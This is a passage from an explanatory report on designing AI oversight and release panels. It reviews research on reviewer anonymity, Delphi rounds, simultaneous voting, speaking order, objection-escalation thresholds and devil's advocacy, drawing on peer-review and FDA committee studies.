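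Each reviewer first submitted a written review with a score. The three or four reviewers of each paper then discussed it on a text forum, where they could also change their scores. A senior meta-reviewer made the final decision. The reviewers knew that the conference was running an experiment, but not what it would measure.

Rastogi and colleagues measured influence by identifying the reviewer whose initial score best matched the final decision. This was the reviewer who had scored the paper highest if the conference accepted it, or lowest if the conference rejected it. They counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. They compared the 242 papers in each condition that had at least one reviewer of each kind.

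| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched only senior reviewers | 50% | 40% |
| Decision matched only junior reviewers | 25% | 29% |
| Decision matched both equally | 25% | 31% |
| Posts per paper by each senior reviewer | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Posts per paper by each junior reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Politeness of posts (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Comfort in expressing an opinion (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.85 |

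Seniors' scores matched the decision less often when the forum hid names. Chance alone would produce a difference in relative influence this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence, especially since Rastogi and colleagues also compared the number of posts and their politeness, and a strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017.

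The 50% does not prove that seniors had too much influence, because there were more of them. They held 63% of the reviewing assignments in the named condition and 60% in the anonymous one. Excluding papers on which seniors and juniors tied, the decision matched the seniors 67% of the time with names shown and 58% with names hidden. So hiding names seems to have brought the seniors' influence roughly into line with their share of the assignments. The comparison is imprecise because those shares include papers whose reviewers were all senior or all junior. The slightly higher share of seniors in the named condition could also account for part of the difference.

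The meta-reviewers could see every reviewer's name in both conditions, so their own respect for senior people can't easily explain the difference. It more likely arose from what the reviewers wrote to one another or how they changed their scores. Hiding names from a panel's chair as well might produce a larger effect, since the meta-reviewers may have deferred somewhat to senior reviewers in both conditions.

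Juniors posted almost exactly as often with names hidden as with names shown. The number of posts per reviewer and paper rose by 14% overall when names were hidden (p = 0.051), and nearly all of the increase came from seniors. The share of reviewers who posted anything about a given paper hardly changed, at 36% with names hidden and 34% with names shown. Perhaps seniors had to argue for views that others would otherwise have accepted because of their names, or felt freer to say things they weren't sure about. Juniors may also have defended their views more firmly without writing more, but the researchers counted posts without classifying them as agreement or disagreement.

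Program chairs had worried that anonymous reviewers would be rude. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to score the politeness of every post and found no significant difference between anonymous and named discussions. The scores were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.42 between repeated scores of the same text. Reviewers also knew that the meta-reviewer could identify them, so the result suggests that people stay polite when their names are hidden from colleagues but not from the person in charge. It is weaker evidence about forums where nobody can identify the participants.

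Reviewers reported feeling slightly less comfortable on average when they were anonymous, and had a slightly weaker sense that others took their opinions seriously, but neither difference was significant. Only 132 reviewers, under a quarter of the total, answered these questions. In a wider survey that included meta-reviewers, respondents weakly preferred hiding names. They ranked feeling safe to express an opinion first among six considerations and politeness last. People can evidently value anonymity as a protection without noticing that it makes them more comfortable.

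The trial did not measure whether the conference made better decisions. If senior reviewers judge papers more accurately, decisions that matched their scores less often could have been worse. Acceptance rates were nearly the same in the two conditions, at 36% and 37%, but these rates don't show whether the conference accepted the right papers. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that researchers could find out by writing papers with known flaws and seeing whether reviewers catch them, although this would take a lot of reviewers' time. In *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, a shorter report on the trial, the same team writes that later computer science conferences have drawn on the findings and moved further towards anonymity.

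UAI reviewers know about machine learning and probably have training similar to that of AI oversight panel members, but their working relationships are different. Many reviewers of a conference paper will never meet, and a professor at another university usually has no say over a student's promotion. A junior employee risks more by contradicting a department head, so anonymity might help her more, if she can keep it.

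### More criticism, but not better decisions

Earlier laboratory results on anonymity are also mixed. *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003) summarises a meta-analysis by Postmes and Lea of nine experiments with 264 groups and 1,101 participants. All the groups used meeting software that could hide who wrote each comment. Anonymous groups made more remarks, especially critical ones, but they did not produce significantly more ideas, make significantly better decisions or feel more satisfied with their decisions.

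The increase in criticism is encouraging for an oversight panel, but a critical remark helps only if it contains something the group didn't know or leads the group to check a claim. "The early variant stopped refusing on the evasion benchmark" gives the panel something to look up, while "I'm not convinced by these safeguards" adds nothing. Anonymity may produce more vague remarks than specific ones.

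People also follow views whose source they know nothing about. Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose one of four opinions about each of ten inkblots, and later to choose again. In the second round, anonymous comments influenced up to half of the participants' choices, but had less effect on people who were confident in their first choice. Participants had little reason to resist because an inkblot has no right answer, but the result shows that much conformity remains when credentials are hidden. A junior reviewer who doubts that a model is safe may still feel pressure to agree when five anonymous messages say it is.

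### Losing track of who knows what

Anonymity has a clear cost when one member knows much more than the others. Suppose three people must judge a biosecurity question. One is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, while the other two are each right 60% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently. If the panel knows which view is the specialist's, it should follow that view and will be right 90% of the time. If it can't tell and takes the majority view, it will be right only 79% of the time:

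0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.792

In the earlier panel, where one member was right 80% of the time and the other two were each right 70% of the time, hiding identities would not make the panel's decisions less accurate, because the majority was already right more often than the strongest member. So a company should be more reluctant to hide expertise on specialised questions than on questions that all the members can judge fairly well.

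Real panels also exchange reasons, and a specialist can often show what she knows by explaining it. Hiding her credentials probably loses little when others can check her reasons, for example in a transcript. It loses more when her judgment rests on experience that is hard to put into words. The annotator who spent six years on a crisis line may recognise suicidal intent in a question about painkillers without being able to say exactly why.

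She could tell the others about her six years, but then the distinguished chip designer could reveal credentials too. Some respondents to the UAI survey reported that well-known researchers had revealed their identity in anonymous discussions to sway them, and one described a meta-reviewer who had given away a reviewer's name. Anonymity then protects only the people who keep to the rule, who are unlikely to be the most powerful. Claims of expertise are also hard to verify in an anonymous forum, so a panel that allows them needs someone who knows the members' names and can vouch for the claims.

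Respondents mentioned other losses. Juniors learn less about reviewing from seniors when they can't see whose example they are following. People who hope to impress their colleagues may also write better reviews when their names are visible.

### Names and effort

Peer review offers some evidence on whether people take more care when others know who they are. In a trial that van Rooyen and colleagues published in 1998, the medical journal BMJ randomly varied whether it told a manuscript's two reviewers each other's identities. The quality of the reviews, the reviewers' recommendations and the time they took hardly differed. This suggests that reviewers don't become careless when a fellow reviewer can't identify them. But the reviewers wrote separate reports for an editor and did not have to agree on anything, so the trial doesn't show whether names lead one reviewer to give way to another.

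Revealing reviewers' names to the people whose work they review may matter more. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes a study in which 76% of reviewers agreed to sign their reviews. Signed reviews were better and more courteous than unsigned ones, and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. On a safety panel, signing would similarly lead to more careful reports but fewer objections. A company would have to decide whether the extra care was worth having fewer objections. It might prefer to get that care by showing reviewers' names to the chair but not to the team that built the model.

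### Guessing who wrote it

Software can hide the names on comments without making the writers hard to identify. Hayne and colleagues had run more than 200 meetings with anonymous software, and noticed that during breaks people tried to work out who had said what. To test how well people could do this, they studied 124 business students in 32 groups of three to five who had already worked together for about four months. Each group spent 45 minutes typing anonymous comments about privacy and ethics at work, such as whether an employer may secretly read its employees' e-mail. The students then guessed who had written each comment in a sample, leaving a blank if they weren't sure.

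The students named the right author in 60% of their guesses, compared with 35% expected by chance. Counting blanks as failures lowers the figure to 43%. Some groups were right only 39% of the time and others 83%. Students who had communicated more with the rest of their group did better, while the length of a comment and how vividly its author wrote made no difference. Jokes were the most common clue to an author's identity.

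Anonymity protects people better in larger groups. Hayne and colleagues also describe a field study of seven groups with 13 to 26 members, who had known one another for five years on average. Members correctly guessed who had written an anonymous comment 12% of the time, which is about twice the rate expected by chance but low enough to give a nervous employee some protection. Most oversight panels are closer in size to the student groups.

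A panel member's knowledge can identify her more reliably than her writing style can. Any student in a discussion of workplace privacy could have made most of the points, but only someone who has read a model's test transcripts can report that it stopped refusing in them. If only one tester read them, everyone knows who wrote the message. This is a problem because the concerns a panel most needs to hear are often ones that only one person could have raised. Giving each set of transcripts to two readers would help, since either of them could then be the author.

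Wrong guesses also do damage. Two in five of the students' guesses were wrong, and on a panel a wrong guess might lead a manager to resent someone who had never objected. A concern might also get more attention than it deserves because readers believe a senior scientist wrote it. People can sometimes work out rank even when they can't identify names. Hayne and colleagues cite an experiment in which group members who used pseudonyms could accurately identify one another's social status.

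Staying anonymous is even harder when people meet in person. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the same room could post anonymous comments to a shared board. The researchers had to hide everyone's hands from the others with a virtual overlay so that nobody could see who was typing. It would be easier for a company to ask everyone to type at the same time, including those with nothing to add.

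### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi procedure, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces open discussion with rounds of anonymous answers. A coordinator asks each expert for a judgment, usually a number, and often for reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, sometimes with the reasons people gave. The experts never learn who said what. They read the summary and answer again, and after two or more rounds the coordinator takes the median as the panel's answer.

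Reviews of the research disagree about how well this works. In 2001, Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Leaving ties aside, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. They were also more accurate than a plain average of people's separate judgments in twelve studies and less accurate in two. In 1991, Woudenberg found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and thought that its experts converged mainly because the summary put pressure on them to conform. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so neither review settles how well the procedure would work on a panel of specialists judging a rare risk.

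A hypothetical panel shows how the pressure works. Seven reviewers estimate the chance that a model's safeguards will fail seriously within a year. Six say 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%. The seventh, who has read the transcripts, says 30%. The coordinator reports a median of 3%, with the middle half of the answers between 2% and 4%. The seventh reviewer can tell that she is far from everyone else, though the others may not know that anyone said 30%. The median stays at 3% whether she holds firm or gives in and changes her answer to 4%, so her concern can change the panel's answer only if it persuades someone else.

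The coordinator therefore has to pass on reasons along with numbers. If the second round includes the sentence "The early variant stopped refusing on the evasion benchmark", the other reviewers can check the claim and may raise their estimates. The coordinator should also report the highest and lowest answers and keep the first-round answers, so that readers can see that one reviewer started at 30%.

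Even in anonymous rounds, some people change their answers more readily than others, as Teplitskiy and colleagues found in an experiment with medical reviewers. Hiding names keeps a senior expert's status from influencing how others read her answer, but it doesn't make her more willing to reconsider it.

### Hiding some things and showing others

Replacing names with role labels is a compromise between showing everything and hiding everything, but a label that gives rank defeats the purpose. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which four strangers discussed a decision with the label "Senior" or "Junior" on every message. The three seniors formed the majority, evaluated the junior and controlled rewards. The junior held a different view. The researchers used the labels and rewards to pressure the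 junior to comply because they wanted to test whether an AI system could support someone in that position. A panel that hides names but shows job grades would recreate much of that pressure.

Labels that describe what each person has examined look more promising. The forum could show "read all the transcripts" or "designed the benchmark" beside a message instead of the author's name and grade. Members would still learn who has relevant evidence, which the murder-mystery experiments suggest is useful, and the chair could confirm that the labels were accurate. On a small panel, anyone who knows how the team divided the work could often identify the person behind a label. The label would then no longer protect that person from disapproval, although it might still draw attention to their evidence rather than their rank. None of the trials described here tested such labels against full names or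 full anonymity.

Some UAI respondents suggested revealing reviewers' names to one another after the discussion. That would restore some accountability, including for seniors who argued badly. But a junior who expects her department head to see her name next week may be as cautious as if he could see it now. The trial didn't test this arrangement. In its anonymous condition, the meta-reviewer still knew who was speaking. This is the only form of partial anonymity discussed here with evidence from a randomised trial of professional reviewers.

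Permanent anonymity has a drawback for the dissenter too. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that full anonymity lets people in a minority disagree without social risk but can take away their visibility and sense of ownership over their contributions. Someone who speaks openly keeps both but risks distress and being sidelined. If a junior tester anonymously warns that a model will fail and it does, she can't get credit for the warning. A company could keep a sealed record of who wrote each comment and let only the author decide whether to open it. The tester could then stay anonymous if she was wrong and claim the warning if she was right. That would encourage her to speak, though it might also encourage people to file many weak warnings in the hope that one comes true. The chair could discourage this by requiring every anonymous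 concern to cite evidence that another member can check.

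## Independent first judgments, speaking order and voting rules

A panel that leaves names visible can still protect a minority concern if it collects everyone's judgment before members hear each other's views. If a junior tester writes "unsafe" and her reasons before an eminent colleague speaks, he may still talk her out of it, but the panel will have a record of her original judgment and reasoning.

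In the full procedure, each member first writes a private judgment, with reasons and a confidence level. The chair reveals all the judgments at once, and the panel discusses them. Each member then writes a second private judgment, and the chair combines the second judgments using a rule the panel chose in advance.

### The five steps

Suppose the red team has to decide how serious the missing refusals are. Before the meeting, the junior tester writes that she is 75% sure they should delay the release, and cites transcripts in which the early variant answered requests it should have refused. Writing first prevents a cascade, and it probably also makes her hold her view more firmly, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. Her colleagues need her reason as well as her verdict because they can check the transcripts but not the word "unsafe". They can tell from the confidence figure whether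 she is nearly certain or just had to pick a side.

The chair then reveals all the judgments at once, so that no member can wait to see the head of department's judgment before finishing her own. The panel also learns immediately whether its members disagree, which it might never find out if the doubters kept quiet.

Discussion lets panel members share information that only one of them has. If only one member has read the transcripts and the panel just counts first judgments, the others can outvote that member without learning what was in the transcripts. The chair can reduce the pull of the majority by asking for facts before arguments and by discussing the least popular judgment first.

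By the end of the meeting, the tester may have said "fine, I can live with it" to stop an argument she was losing. A second private judgment lets her record that she still thinks the release should wait. It also lets the chair compare what people thought before and after the discussion. If three juniors have all moved towards the senior member's view and none can name a fact that changed their mind, the chair has good reason to distrust the agreement.

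If a panel has no rule fixed beforehand for combining its members' judgments, the chair decides what the panel concluded, and the summary can easily omit a lone objection. A published vote count keeps the objection visible, even to people who never see a formal dissent. In July 2026, for example, a panel that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 8–6, with one abstention, in favour of adding two peptides to a list of drugs that pharmacies may compound in bulk, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*.

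Nobody appears to have tested all five steps together on an AI oversight panel, but researchers have studied several of them separately.

### Who speaks first

Many panels never write anything down before they meet and rely on speaking order instead. They might ask the most junior member to speak first, or the leader to speak last.

In the hypothetical panel, where the senior member is right 80% of the time and the two juniors 70%, the panel does no better than the senior alone if he speaks first. Suppose instead that the juniors speak first. The first reports her own view. If the second has contrary evidence, it exactly cancels the first junior's, so she has no reason to hide it and we can assume she reports it. The senior therefore hears what both of them found, and he should change his mind if both contradict him. If he follows this rule, the panel is right 82.6% of the time overall, as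 often as if everyone had pooled their evidence.

This works less well in a large panel. With ten juniors, once the first two agree, the odds in favour of their answer are

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1

If the first two juniors agree, their combined evidence outweighs the third junior's, and even the senior's, which is worth only 4 to 1. Everyone who speaks later should therefore follow them. If the first two disagree, the next pair can start a cascade in the same way. The panel is right about 84% of the time, compared with 80% if the senior opens and about 93% if all eleven write down their evidence first. Speaking in order of rank, lowest first, mostly changes who starts the cascade, from the senior to two juniors.

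Asking only the leader to wait is simpler, and in a panel of three it has the same effect. But nobody may want to answer a leader who speaks last. A second private judgment after he speaks would at least let the others record that he hadn't convinced them. Neither arrangement helps much if everyone already knows what he thinks, perhaps because he approved the test plan or because his questions all suggest the same conclusion.

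There is little direct evidence about either arrangement. The conference trial by Stelmakh and colleagues found no advantage for the opener's side, but it did not vary the opener's seniority. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Seats determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to be in the voting minority. If late speakers had copied early ones, they should have been in the minority less often. Perhaps the early speakers had already won over the undecided members, or people dissent more freely once the result looks settled. The pattern also appeared in meetings where members voted simultaneously, although the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.045). If this result is real, speaking order may still matter when votes are simultaneous.

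### Voting at the same moment

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on its most difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, the members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. Since then, they have nearly always voted at the same time by pressing buttons, and they announce and explain their individual votes only after the tally. The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

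Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often that had happened. About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only about 9% of sequential votes went against the voter's own assessment. Presumably the earlier votes were often split or agreed with what the next voter thought. Temporary members were more likely than standing members to follow earlier votes, which is a concern for any board that brings in a specialist for one decision. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, because nobody had recorded what the experts thought before they voted.

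In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou analysed the discussions and 1,091 votes in transcripts of 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, or from 45% to an estimated 32% after allowing for differences in the products, questions and committees.

Members also divided the speaking time more equally in the discussions before the votes, and the share of questions that they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Chan and Markou measured the range of topics by placing words on a kind of map, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculating how widely each meeting's words spread out. The spread increased after 2007. They argue that a member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before her own turn can take a less active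 part in the discussion, whereas one who votes at the same time as everyone else needs to find out beforehand what the others know.

Broader discussion is estimated to account for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The remainder was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large and the estimate was very uncertain, so members may well have been copying one another's votes too.

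They also checked what happened to the drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| Outcome after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Given a first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

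The committees had not become more cautious, since they recommended 72% of new drugs after the change and 67% before it. But safety problems have had less time to emerge in newer drugs. When Chan and Markou took this into account, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan calls decisions made by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective", which is a strong conclusion to draw from counts of six and five withdrawals.

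A more basic problem is that every committee switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. Chan and Markou still found the changes in voting and discussion when they compared only the three years on either side of the switch, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow trend a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another change around 2007.

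Members now vote simultaneously on FDA panels, but each vote goes on the public record under the member's name. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, connect the choice of open voting with suspicions of collusion between experts and the drug industry. A secret ballot would better protect a junior member from an angry department head, but it would also stop her colleagues from asking her what she had seen. None of these FDA studies compares secret votes with open ones. The nearest evidence is from Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, where signing made little difference when students were out of sight, but those students had no careers at stake. A company that fears retaliation against members could show the ballots only to the chair and have the chair read out the reasons.

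### What discussion adds

If members have already judged independently, a panel could save time by counting their votes without discussion. An experiment with AI debates gives some support for this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people online and asked them which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic was true. The participants then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, each defended one of the statements, and answered again. Some then discussed the question in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Nobody saw anyone else's credentials.

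The researchers later sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The members of each group had read the same debate but had never voted together.

| | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Groups of three, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
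| Individuals who joined a chat room | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Most of the rise in the first two rows comes from reading the debate rather than from voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate, so majority voting seems to have added only around four points. Weighting the votes by confidence produced the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, a difference too small to show that weighting is better.

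Discussion made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the 127 people in the chat rooms, seven abandoned a correct answer and six abandoned a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Before the discussion, more confident people were more likely to be right. In a larger group that included these people, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. A panel that weights votes by confidence should therefore be wary of ratings that members give after discussion.

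The people in a chat room had presumably all read the same debate, so they had little new information to exchange. They also had no ranks to defer to. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of discussion among equally informed strangers than about a red team in which one person has read the transcripts.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, instructing some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, while simple voting ended at 54%. Most of the loss under the consensus rule came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% when it didn't.

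In the panels that did not have to agree, the researchers also compared how often minority judges gave way when they were right and when they were wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority judges gave way | Mistaken minority judges gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

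In the uniform panels, a judge was more likely to be persuaded to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. The opposite was true in the varied panels, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58% to 64%. The effect of variety on whether judges moved toward or away from the correct answer was statistically clear only in panels of seven. The judges in the varied panels ran on different AI models and had different invented personal backgrounds, so we don't know which difference helped. The AI judges had no promotions to worry about and also saw no credentials, so forcing a panel to agree can evidently reduce accuracy even when status plays no part.

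Discussion can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health and put them on four panels to judge a common pool of 25 cancer research proposals. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. A proposal that did well in one panel might therefore have done badly in another whose members agreed just as closely. The researchers had expected agreement between panels to rise. The size of the fall is uncertain because only 12 proposals were discussed by more than one panel.

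The scoring rules probably created some of the agreement. Three reviewers who had studied a proposal announced their final scores aloud, and the other members then scored it privately. But the others were supposed to stay within the range of the three announced scores or tell the panel if they didn't, so someone who strongly disagreed couldn't do so privately. The range rule can't explain all of the agreement, though, because agreement also rose among the three reviewers, from 0.09 to 0.55.

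Public scores can change quickly. In one exchange, three reviewers had each given a proposal a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. One reviewer changed her score to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. All three may have been persuaded, but a written second judgment would have been better evidence of that.

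Earlier research had raised doubts about these discussions. Pier and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, who randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the reviewers' judgments more reliable. Other studies, such as one by Obrecht and colleagues in 2007, looked at single panels or isolated sets of panels, so it is hard to tell whether another panel would have agreed.

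In UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier asks, "Would it be better for the reviewers not to meet?" For FDA committees, the answer seems to be no. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how accurate the committees would have been with less deliberation, and concluded that cutting it would generally make them much less accurate. Deliberation here mostly means members questioning the FDA's staff and the manufacturer, who know things the committee doesn't. The model assumes that members have no private information, so it can't detect a junior member who keeps a finding to herself. Discussion is probably most useful when members can question somebody with new evidence or open the transcripts together, and least useful when they just compare scores.

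### How many objections are enough

A majority vote suits questions that every member can judge, but it is a poor way to detect a rare hazard because most members may not have noticed it. Panels can address this with an escalation rule that sets how many members must raise a concern before the panel has to investigate.

Suppose a model has a rare hazard, and each of five members notices it with probability 0.3. When there is no hazard, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. If the members judge independently, the chance that at least one notices a real hazard is

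1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The chance that exactly one notices it is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 0.36, so the chance that two or more do is 0.47. The last two columns of the table show what these probabilities imply for 1,000 cases, of which 10 contain a hazard.

| Investigate if | Hazards caught | False alarms when there is no hazard | Hazards caught in 1,000 cases | Needless investigations in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
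| A majority objects | 16% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Any two members object | 47% | 2.3% | 4.7 | 22 |
| Any one member objects | 83% | 23% | 8.3 | 224 |

Under majority rule, the panel misses five hazards out of six, even though at least one member usually notices. If any one member can trigger an investigation, the panel catches most hazards, but nearly all its investigations turn out to be false alarms.

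The best rule depends on how the burden of a second look compares with the harm of missing a hazard. In this example, there is a real hazard in about one in 57 cases when exactly one member objects, and in about one in eight when exactly two do. So if an investigation reliably settles the matter, the panel should act on a lone objection when missing a hazard would be more than 57 times as bad as investigating. If missing one would be between 8 and 57 times as bad, the panel should wait for two objections. For a release board, a second look might take two days of testing, while a missed hazard could do enormous harm, so one objection should often be enough. An annotation project might wait for two if the labels matter little, but one should be enough if a second reader needs only a minute to check a possible sign of suicidal intent.

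The thresholds also depend on how common hazards are. If one case in ten contained a hazard, a lone objection would be right about one time in six, and acting on it would be much easier to justify.

The calculation assumes that all five members looked at the same evidence and had an equal chance of noticing the problem, so the silence of four members counts against the fifth's objection. If only the junior tester read the transcripts, her colleagues' silence is not evidence against her objection. It then has about a 6% chance of being right instead of just under 2%, and a second look is justified if missing a hazard would be at least about 18 times as bad as taking that look. A panel that counts objections without asking who examined what will give hers too little weight.

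Independence matters too. Suppose half of all hazards are obvious and half are subtle, and each member notices an obvious one with probability 0.55 and a subtle one with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but a panel that acts on any single objection now catches only 60% of hazards instead of 83%. It catches nearly all the obvious ones and misses most of the subtle ones, because a hazard that is hard for one member to notice is hard for the others too. Five members who read the same summary of the test results are likely to have this problem. Adding a sixth reader of the summary would help less than asking one of the five to read the transcripts.

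The panel should count objections from the first private judgments, before anyone can withdraw one. If a lone objector backs down half the time during discussion, the panel in the original example catches 65% of hazards instead of 83%. Discussion can still shorten an investigation or show that it isn't needed, but someone should have to check the evidence first.

Members may also change their behaviour once they know the rule. Some might hesitate to object if a single objection delays a launch and everyone will know whose it was. Others might protect themselves by objecting to anything doubtful. If the false-alarm probability doubled to 0.1 per member, a panel that acted on any single objection would investigate 41% of harmless cases. A company could limit both problems by making the first response small. One objection would require another member to spend an hour reviewing the evidence,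 and the release would stop only if there were a second objection or the first could not be resolved.

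## Devil's advocates and AI-written counterarguments

Private judgments and escalation rules only help if somebody objects. When nobody does, a panel can appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the option the others favour, whether or not she believes her argument. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to look for everything discreditable about candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional post in 1983.

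A related method, dialectical inquiry, requires the critic to propose an alternative. Cosier calls this the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, and suggests that criticism alone may bring the same benefits. On a release board, a devil's advocate might list the ways a model's safeguards could fail. Under dialectical inquiry, she would also have to defend a rival plan, such as releasing the model to a few vetted customers first. That takes more work, but it gives members with doubts an option to support besides delay.

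### Appointing an opponent

Researchers often compare these methods with an "expert approach", in which a group starts from an analysis and proposal by staff experts. A release board that receives a recommendation from the head of testing works similarly. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that past research found both methods better than the expert approach. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research as finding that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not.

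Some of this research tested individuals, with no colleague acting as the advocate. In a 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people read the critique or watched it on videotape. Such experiments show that a good critique can improve a person's thinking, but they don't test what happens when a junior employee has to deliver it to her department head.

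*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published since 1969. Experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies with practising managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that only the managers' groups had leaders, so the experiments are again a poor guide to panels whose members differ in rank.

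Most of the older experiments also gave every group member the same information. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on groups whose members knew different things. They used the murder mystery from Stasser's research and asked one member of each experimental group to play the advocate. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, the advocates were told to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage the others to think differently. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely.

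Groups with a devil's advocate also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a good decision harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They also note that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that members' own facts point more firmly in the wrong direction. Nobody observed the advocates at work, so it is unclear what they did that helped or caused the friction.

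In a German experiment, having group members take turns arguing for each option brought out more information but did not improve decisions. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006), 84 students in groups of three chose among three options, such as apartments or job candidates. In half of the groups, each student argued for one option for three minutes, and then the students swapped until everyone had defended all three. These groups mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in the other groups, and the gap had widened by the third and fourth tasks.

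Yet on the three tasks with a hidden profile, only 7% of all decisions were correct, and decision quality did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. All three students in a group usually favoured the same wrong option at first. When a majority initially favoured an option, the group chose it 91% of the time, and no group found the right answer unless someone had preferred it from the beginning. Hearing more facts apparently did little to change anyone's mind. However, with only 14 groups in each condition, the study had roughly an even chance of missing a moderate improvement.

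The rotation did no obvious harm either. On the fourth task, where everyone's facts pointed to the right option, 89% of the groups chose it.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

Nemeth had doubted for years that an appointed opponent could replace a real one, and in 1998 began an experiment to test this. Groups of four people, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low award. The computers replaced the other members' messages with scripted ones, so each participant saw two people agree with her. In some groups, the third person also agreed. In others, the third person argued for a high award and was presented either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter, with the same arguments in both cases.

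Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. The advocate seems to have given them practice in rebutting objections.

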